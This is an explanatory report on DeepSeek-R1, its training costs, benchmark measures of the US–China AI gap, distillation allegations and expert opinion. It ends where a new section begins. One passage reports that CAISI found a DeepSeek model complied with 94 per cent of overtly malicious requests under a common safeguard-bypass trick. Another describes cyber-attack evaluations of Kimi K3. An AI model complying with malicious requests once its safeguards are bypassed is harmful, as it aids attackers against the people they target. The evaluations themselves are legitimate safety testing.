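# DeepSeek-R1, the US–China AI gap, and how investors, companies and governments responded

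## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and why it was news

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that came close to the best American model of its kind on tests of mathematics and programming, and it let anyone download the model for free. A week later DeepSeek's chat app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia, the American company whose chips most such models run on, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Many observers concluded that China had almost caught up with the United States in AI. Investors, rival companies and governments then had to decide how to respond. Economists who study contests have predictions about how competitors behave once they learn the race is close.

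### The company and the model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015 that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer brought technical experience as well as money. Trading firms of this type run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster, and Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, traced some of the company's methods to that practice. By mid-2022 High-Flyer also owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number that at most four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, could match.

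R1 is based on V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters. A design called mixture of experts routes each piece of text through a small part of the network, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters at a time and takes less computation to run than its size suggests.

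R1 added reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers; OpenAI had introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's training method. The model produces 16 answers to a question with a checkable result, such as a maths problem, and a program scores each one. Training then compares each score with the group's average (the score minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation) and makes the above-average answers more likely. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, this way without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew longer and included more checks and second attempts. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek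 added rounds of training on written examples.

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. It did not release the training data, as Mercer, Spillard and Martin pointed out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), so R1 is an open-weight model but not fully open source. Customers who did not want to run the model themselves could pay to use it through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another company's model. APIs charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. R1 cost $0.55 per million tokens sent in and $2.19 per million tokens sent back, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost about 27 times as much, at $15 and $60, according to the price table in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

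A low price does not prove a low cost, though. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win users. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, which attracted almost no attention.

All this takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful of these chips from China. The first rules set limits on processing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the processing power of its flagship H100 but exchanged data more slowly. It could legally sell the H800 to China until the US government closed the loophole in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.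 Allen reported that US officials had expected the rules to leave Chinese buyers with a chip from 2017, but knew by December 2022 that they had not.

### From December to the end of January

The dates below come from DeepSeek's two papers, Allen and Mercer and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and puts its training cost at $5.576 million |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office; Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, releases a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5 |
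| 22 January | ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, releases Doubao-1.5-pro, a low-priced general model |
| 24 January | R1 ties for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote blind between two answers |
| 25 January | Researchers in Hong Kong publish a small-scale version of R1-Zero's training |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app leads the US App Store; shares in Nvidia and other technology companies fall |
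| 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases a new reasoning model, o3-mini |

Markets often move within minutes of news, but they took a week to react to R1. The $5.576 million cost figure had been public even longer, since December, and the R1 paper as first published gave no figure for compute, so the alarm on 27 January was not a response to a new number.

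Specialists noticed DeepSeek before other groups did. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked mentions of DeepSeek in seventeen communities on the social network Bluesky. Mentions rose slightly among AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers soon after 20 January. In communities further from the subject, mentions stayed almost flat until the 27th and then jumped at the same time.

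Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's American rival Anthropic, suspected that the news spread from the first group to the second because of R1's user interface. R1 showed users its chain of reasoning, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, while o1 showed only the final answer. Allen agreed. He argued that users of free chatbots had never seen a chatbot's reasoning before and enjoyed it, that their interest and the model's Chinese origin drew in the press, and that the press coverage brought down technology shares.

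The Bluesky timings only partly fit that sequence. In nearly all the groups that Huynh and colleagues could measure reliably, activity peaked on 28 January, counting anyone who had posted in the previous 24 hours, so much of the talk came during or after the fall in share prices. In Taboga's account, prices moved once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has separated their effects. If price and reasoning ability had been enough to cause alarm, Google's cheaper model should have caused it in December. R1 differed in that it was Chinese, had open weights and showed its reasoning.

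### What the training figures count

The most widely repeated claim at the time was that DeepSeek had done for about $6 million what cost American companies hundreds of millions or more. In its own accounts, DeepSeek described a narrower cost, which it calculated by multiplying GPU hours (one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Training stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
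|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, which is the main omission. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek mostly ran in its own data centres. The R1 figure excludes the cost of the V3 base model, on which R1 was built, and of preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which the company mentions without giving a cost.

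DeepSeek also published the R1 figure late, in the version of the paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. In January, Patel and colleagues had interpreted its absence as deliberate, reasoning that the true figure would reveal more chips than the company's account implied. The published figure was small, at 512 chips running for about 198 hours and then for about another 80. Their suspicion therefore looks wrong, at least for the final runs.

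*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's dimensions that training the model should have needed about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The estimate cannot confirm how much computation DeepSeek actually used, but it does show that the reported figure is plausible.

DeepSeek also made a real saving compared with American models, though a smaller one than headlines suggested. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's total with the 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many and on better chips, that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower quality. The comparison with Llama may overstate the saving, however. Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3, at a few tens of millions of dollars, which would make V3 perhaps four to nine times cheaper.

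Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and a further $944 million to operate them. They believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. High-Flyer shared those machines and used some of them for trading. The estimate deserves some caution because it rests on anonymous industry sources. Allen and Amodei both cite the chip count, but they took it from SemiAnalysis, so their citations are not independent evidence for it.

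The $6 million and $1.6 billion figures are compatible because they cover different costs. A competent team using the published method would pay roughly $6 million to repeat the successful run on rented chips. The $1.6 billion is closer to the cost of building a company that could develop the method. In January 2025, many people compared DeepSeek's figure for the first kind of cost with an American company's figure for the second, which gives a ratio that means very little.

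### Four questions and two kinds of news

People who argued about R1 were often arguing about different things. Some cared about how good a model a Chinese company could now build. R1 was fairly clear evidence on that question, since it roughly matched o1 on mathematics.

Others wanted to know how fast China was catching up, which is much harder to judge from a single release. R1 came four months after o1, which looks quick. Amodei attributed this to the newness of the training method, as did Patel and colleagues. They argued that companies had spent so little on this kind of training that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still produced large gains, so any company with a strong base model could catch up for a while. Both expected the leaders to pull ahead again. However, Moonshot and ByteDance released strong models in the same week as R1, so DeepSeek was not the only Chinese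 company with the necessary skill.

The measured gap is the distance between the best American and Chinese models on tests, while the perceived gap is the distance that a particular group believes exists. In the last week of January, the perceived gap shrank abruptly for millions of people because of evidence that specialists already had.

A third dispute concerned export controls. The Brookings commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to economise. Some of V3's engineering does look designed for chips with slow links. Allen and Amodei replied that DeepSeek had trained on chips it could buy before the rules covered them, so its success showed a lag in the policy rather than a failure. Liang, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said that money had never been the obstacle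 and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls did nothing. The dispute remains unsettled because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

The remaining question was what such capability costs, and it matters a good deal whether R1 was news about position or about cost. News about position means that a rival is closer to the leader than people had thought, while news about cost means that a given capability takes less money or compute than they had thought, whoever builds it. Suppose an American company plans to spend $1 billion on its next model and believes its nearest Chinese rival is two years behind. If it learns that the rival is six months behind, it would naturally hurry and perhaps spend more. If it learns only that the planned model now costs $250 million, it could build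 the same model and save $750 million. For governments, a close rival is a reason to guard chips more tightly, but a method that needs less compute makes restricting chips less effective, because a rival can do more with a few of them.

A company that finds a cheaper way to train models might not spend less on training. Amodei gives an illustrative curve on which a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If a discovery doubles efficiency, the 40 per cent model costs $5 million, and $10 million buys a model that solves about 46 per cent. He argues that companies always choose the better model and then raise their budgets. If he is right, cheaper training is good for chipmakers, and he called Nvidia's fall baffling. He runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and he was writing to defend export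 controls, so he had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had done.

He also doubted that R1 and V3 revealed much about cost. He estimated that training costs were already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was about a year newer than the American models it resembled and somewhat weaker, so a model eight times cheaper to train would have been on trend. Allen, who had less at stake, reached much the same conclusion and thought the surprise was that a Chinese lab had built such a model. On this view, well-informed observers learned something about where Chinese labs stood but little about cost. Most investors didn't know about the trend, so for them the main news was the low cost. President Trump responded to both the competition and the cost. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, by Mok, quotes him calling DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and also describes him welcoming it as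 a positive development, because "you'll spend less" for, he hoped, the same solution.

R1 was both kinds of news at once, so it is hard to tell which one a given investor, company or government was responding to. A comparison with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, helps somewhat. K3 was also a Chinese model near the frontier, but its prices were much closer to those of its American competitors. Taboga recorded the heaviest losses after K3 among rival Chinese AI companies, whereas after R1 they were among chipmakers. He interprets K3 as news of one more credible supplier and R1 as news about how much compute the industry would need, though he warns that other large events were moving markets in both weeks.

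## Tests of how far Chinese models were behind

The claim that R1 had matched o1 was based on scores that DeepSeek itself published. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, about a month before R1.

| Test | Content | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | American school maths competition | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition-style maths problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
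| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions. R1's lead on AIME 2024 is also only 0.6 percentage points. The competition had 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the lead is about a fifth of a problem.

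R1 was level with o1 on maths and contest programming, where DeepSeek had concentrated its reasoning training. It was 4 points behind on science, 8 on editing code and 17 on factual questions, so saying that it "roughly matched o1" is generous for those tests.

### Counting R1's lag in months

People usually measure the gap between the two countries in months, which requires choosing an American model to count from. The research group Epoch AI helps with this choice by publishing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. R1 scored 139.3 on it.

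| American model | Date | ECI score | R1's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Released 12 September 2024 | 135.3 | 4 points ahead, 4.3 months later |
| o1 | Released 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 3 points behind, 1.1 months later |
| o3 | Announced 20 December 2024, released 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 7 points behind |

On competition maths alone, R1's lag can be measured from the release of the full o1, which gives 34 days. On the ECI, that is too short because R1 had not reached o1's level. Counting from o1-preview gives 130 days, which is slightly too long because R1 was better than o1-preview. US models passed R1's level at some point between those two releases.

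The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, o1's 3-point lead over R1 equals about two and a half months of progress. Adding the month between their releases gives a rough estimate that R1 was about 3.6 months behind. The uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, though, so even their order is not certain.

The calculation can't be done for o3, because R1 never reached o3's level. Nor did any other Chinese model in Epoch's comparison, which includes models released up to mid-December 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. Measured from that announcement, Chinese developers were almost a year behind and still had not caught up.

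The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, names two ways to measure the gap between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published estimates are backward-looking, since forward-looking ones require a forecast. The two gaps would be equal if both sides progressed at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower is slower.

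### Ways of measuring the gap

Single benchmarks are the easiest measure to understand, but strong models score close to the maximum on them. Both R1 and o1 scored above 96 per cent on MATH-500, so their scores could be close even if their abilities differed greatly. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers choose which results to publish.

Human preference ratings don't use a fixed set of questions. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its users' blind votes into ratings like those in chess. The ratings measure whether people like a model's answers, which matters commercially. But voters often can't tell whether a hard proof or a long program is correct, and they tend to reward length and formatting. R1 tied for first place in January 2025 in a version of the ranking that corrects for style.

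Composite indices rely less on any single test, but their results depend on how they combine the tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares AI models, uses weights that people choose. By scaling01's count, 58 per cent of the weight goes to agent tasks (multi-step work with software tools) and short coding problems. The ECI instead uses models' results to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best predicts each model's results. This gives more credit for hard tests, but a single number still does not show differences between subjects. Neither index accounts for how many copies of a model a country could afford to run.

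Government evaluations can include private tests that no developer has trained on. But outsiders can't check those tests, and the agencies have interests of their own.

### What the US government's tests found

The main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of R1, R1's May 2025 update and a newer DeepSeek model, V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

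CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The announcement was openly political, and quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read the summary with some care, though its capability results point in the same direction as Epoch's.

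In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. CAISI took it as a sign that more Chinese companies were reaching the level of China's best models.

The most informative of these evaluations covers DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, using a statistical model that treats AI systems like students taking an exam. Each system *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

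p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
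|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro came close to American models on well-known public tests but was far behind on private ones. CAISI calculated that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked comparable to American models only two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

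CAISI's figure deserves considerable weight, even though the agency has an interest in the answer. The agency committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check for errors. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which favoured DeepSeek.

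### Was R1 a jump?

Epoch's scores allow a comparison between R1 and Chinese models from before and after it. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 in June 2024, and a later Alibaba model scored 145.3 in July 2025. A straight line between them rises by almost 18 points a year and reaches 136.3 on the day DeepSeek released R1. R1 scored 3 points above that, which puts it about two months ahead of the line. This is only a rough check, because the choice of end points is arbitrary and R1's score is uncertain by about 2 points either way.

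Much of the improvement had also come before R1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.3 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 scored 136.5, less than 3 points below R1. Epoch gives V3 and its March 2025 update a single score, which may overstate the original's performance. R1 therefore seems to have been part of a steep trend, though it came slightly early. American scores had also risen steeply in the same months, from 130.0 for Anthropic's best model in June 2024 to 142.3 for o1 in December.

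Measured in months, the gap shrank a lot before R1. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a minimum of four, so R1 arrived near the narrowest point. The gap did not keep closing after that, as Chinese models' failure to match o3 in 2025 shows.

For 2026, comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a close substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months on the ECI since January, up slightly from the three months their group estimated in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months,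 from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

A four-month lag in 2026 may also represent more progress than the same lag did in 2025. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponded to 8 ECI points, which implies that the frontier was advancing by roughly 24 points a year. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Estimates of how far behind it was differ by more than the gap could plausibly have changed over the previous year. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. Taboga records that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, placing third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

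K3 did best where people judged the results by eye. The Decoder reported that it ranked first on Arena's test of building web pages, with a rating of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. Under the standard chess-style rating formula, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of votes between the two. According to the same article, K3 scored about 39 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems on which some American models scored close to 90.

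The British and American institutes tested K3 on hacking tasks and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark asks models to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it was better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, previously the strongest open model at these tasks. The institutes called the results preliminary and had only a small set of tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured the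 most those models could do rather than what customers could get from them.

The two composite indices give very different lags for K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which is between the scores of two older OpenAI models and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

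The ECI figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because the Artificial Analysis index gives so much weight to tasks on which K3 was strong. A company that wants a coding assistant might reasonably prefer the index. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, guessed that the lag was six months and thought it was at least four. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

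Estimates published after July did not settle how far behind Chinese models were. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a study by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months as a possibility, not a measurement.

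| What the estimate covers | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model, May 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| R1, January 2025 | 1.1 to 4.3 | Release dates of o1 and o1-preview |
| Open models in cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | UK institute, quoted by Clark |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
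| Kimi K3, July 2026, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Open models, September 2026 | 4 | Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese models, November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 | Ahmed |

Since R1, most broad measures of the gap have been between four and eight months. A trend is hard to find because the measures use different methods, and the choice of method can change the result by several months.

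### Percentages and months

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage, which tends to make it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 10 to 15 per cent on average over the year to spring 2026, then at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October.

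The 2025 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena and found that the American lead had fallen from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). If the two editions are comparable, the lead grew slightly in the year after R1.

A percentage gap and a lag in months can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 75, a gap of about 6 per cent. If American scores have been rising by 10 points a year, the Chinese model is six months behind. If they have been rising by only 5, perhaps because the remaining questions are very hard, the same 6 per cent gap means it is a year behind.

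The percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro was 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's school-maths benchmark and 44 per cent behind on PortBench. If most of the tests are easy, the average gap will be small even when the gap on the hard ones is large.

Arena percentages also depend on the zero point of a chess-style rating, which is arbitrary. K3's lead over Fable 5 in web design was 48 points, or 2.9 per cent of its rating. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut that lead to 1.8 per cent without changing any of the predicted votes. A fall in one organisation's percentage, measured the same way each time, does suggest that Chinese models have gained ground on those tests, but readers can learn very little from the level of the percentage. Gaps measured in months are easier to interpret, but they jump whenever either side releases a model.

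### Models the public cannot use

All these measures compare models that outsiders can test, but American companies often have better models that they have not released. When R1 came out, o3 was still three months from release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for selected partners only, and its staff had been using a version since 24 February. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos would score about 161 on the ECI, more than 5 points above K3, which came out three months after the Mythos announcement. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos around March 2027. That would be a forward-looking gap of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking figure for K3.

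However, Chinese companies also finish models some time before releasing them. If American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, comparing release dates understates the gap by three months, not four. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the Chinese delay is. scaling01 thought more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month, and suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was unclear. Public comparisons probably understate the American lead, but by how much is a guess.

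Customers can buy only released models, so the gap between those models is what matters to them. Unreleased models matter more to a government worried about which country will first have a dangerous capability.

### Distillation

Another objection is that some Chinese models owe part of their performance to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence.

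DeepSeek responded in the R1 paper that it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that some of those web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This denial covers only the first stage of V3's training, not the later ones.

R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples to imitate, which is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not rely on distillation alone. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a lot of worked reasoning, some of it possibly from American models, and this may have made learning to reason easier.

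In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific allegation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, so it has an interest in making the claim. Its figures also don't measure how much the exchanges improved any Chinese model.

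Others have looked for traces of distillation in the test results. scaling01 noticed that since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain that, but so would the advantage of following a path others had found, or a habit of training for well-known benchmarks. scaling01 admitted that the timing was weak evidence.

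Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the safeguards on public American models block much hacking work, which leaves fewer outputs to copy.

Even if distillation explains a large part of the Chinese models' scores, the measured gap stands, because the models can still do what the tests show. But dependence on distillation would change the forecast. A company that learns mainly from its rival's outputs can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and it will fall back if the rival cuts off access. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons that Chinese models may fall further behind. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

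## What experts and the public believed about the gap

Most of the narrowing in test scores came before R1's release in January 2025. Beliefs about the gap changed on a different timetable, and some prominent people changed their minds at other times. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who campaigns on AI policy, had decided in November 2024 that China had caught up.

### Statements before and after R1

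Schmidt's view is the easiest to follow because he gave it so often. In October 2023 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States led China in AI. He later told Bloomberg, probably in 2024, that the lead was "two or three years probably", an eternity in his field, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Back at Harvard in November 2024, he said the United States was falling behind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported his reasons, which included Chinese subsidies, plentiful electricity and powerful home-made chips. (DeepSeek, as it turned out, trained on Nvidia's.)

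Eric Schmidt admitted in an interview about his new book that he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). Chinese companies had just released models that he considered rivals of the best American ones. ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024) reports that he made a similar statement on 15 December, five weeks before R1's release.

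So Schmidt had little left to revise in his view when he called DeepSeek "a turning point" on 28 January, in an op-ed summarised in The Star's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025). He used it to call for more investment in AI infrastructure. By December 2025, he had put the United States back in front, since *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) explains how it could remain the leader. Test results gave less reason for these swings. On Epoch's index, Chinese models were close by late 2024 but still behind.

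Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gave the clearest numbers. In March 2025 he told Reuters that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind "in everything". He now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas (The Kathmandu Post, 2025). Both figures come from that interview, so hindsight may have shaped the earlier one. In May 2024 he had said, more vaguely, that Chinese users had not yet had their "ChatGPT moment" (Fortune, 2024). The six-to-nine-month figure does match the seven-month average that Epoch measured. Lee also had a commercial reason to say that Chinese AI was doing well.

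Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, never estimated the gap in months. In a July 2024 op-ed, he wrote that the United States had a lead but that keeping it was "far from guaranteed" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). That December he said the country needed the world's best AI infrastructure to lead (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI made a similar case in policy proposals published a week before R1, warning that without quick action, investment would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party, according to Semafor's summary.

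After R1's release, Altman called it "a very good model" and said OpenAI would produce better ones but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). This is better evidence of what he believed than the earlier warnings. OpenAI had already been asking for infrastructure when it thought its lead was larger, so the request is weak evidence of the size of the gap. Admitting to a smaller lead is awkward for a company that raises money on the strength of its models, although it may also have helped OpenAI's case in Washington.

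R1 seems to have changed Dario Amodei's views the least. He wrote that V3 should have made people take notice in December and that Anthropic "certainly did". He estimated that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputed this comparison because the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was better at coding came out later, which would make V3's lag shorter than he implied. It concluded that Chinese open models had caught up with closed American ones and might soon lead.

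In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called DeepSeek's model probably the best work to come out of China, but saw "no actual new scientific advance" in it (NBC Miami, *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*). He also called the cost claims "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). In January 2026 he said that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind, closer than expected one or two years earlier (Gülen, 2026). Because Hassabis competes with Chinese developers, his later concession is more convincing than his earlier criticism.

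Of these five people, only Lee put a number on a change of mind that followed R1, and he did it from memory.

### Was R1 a turning point?

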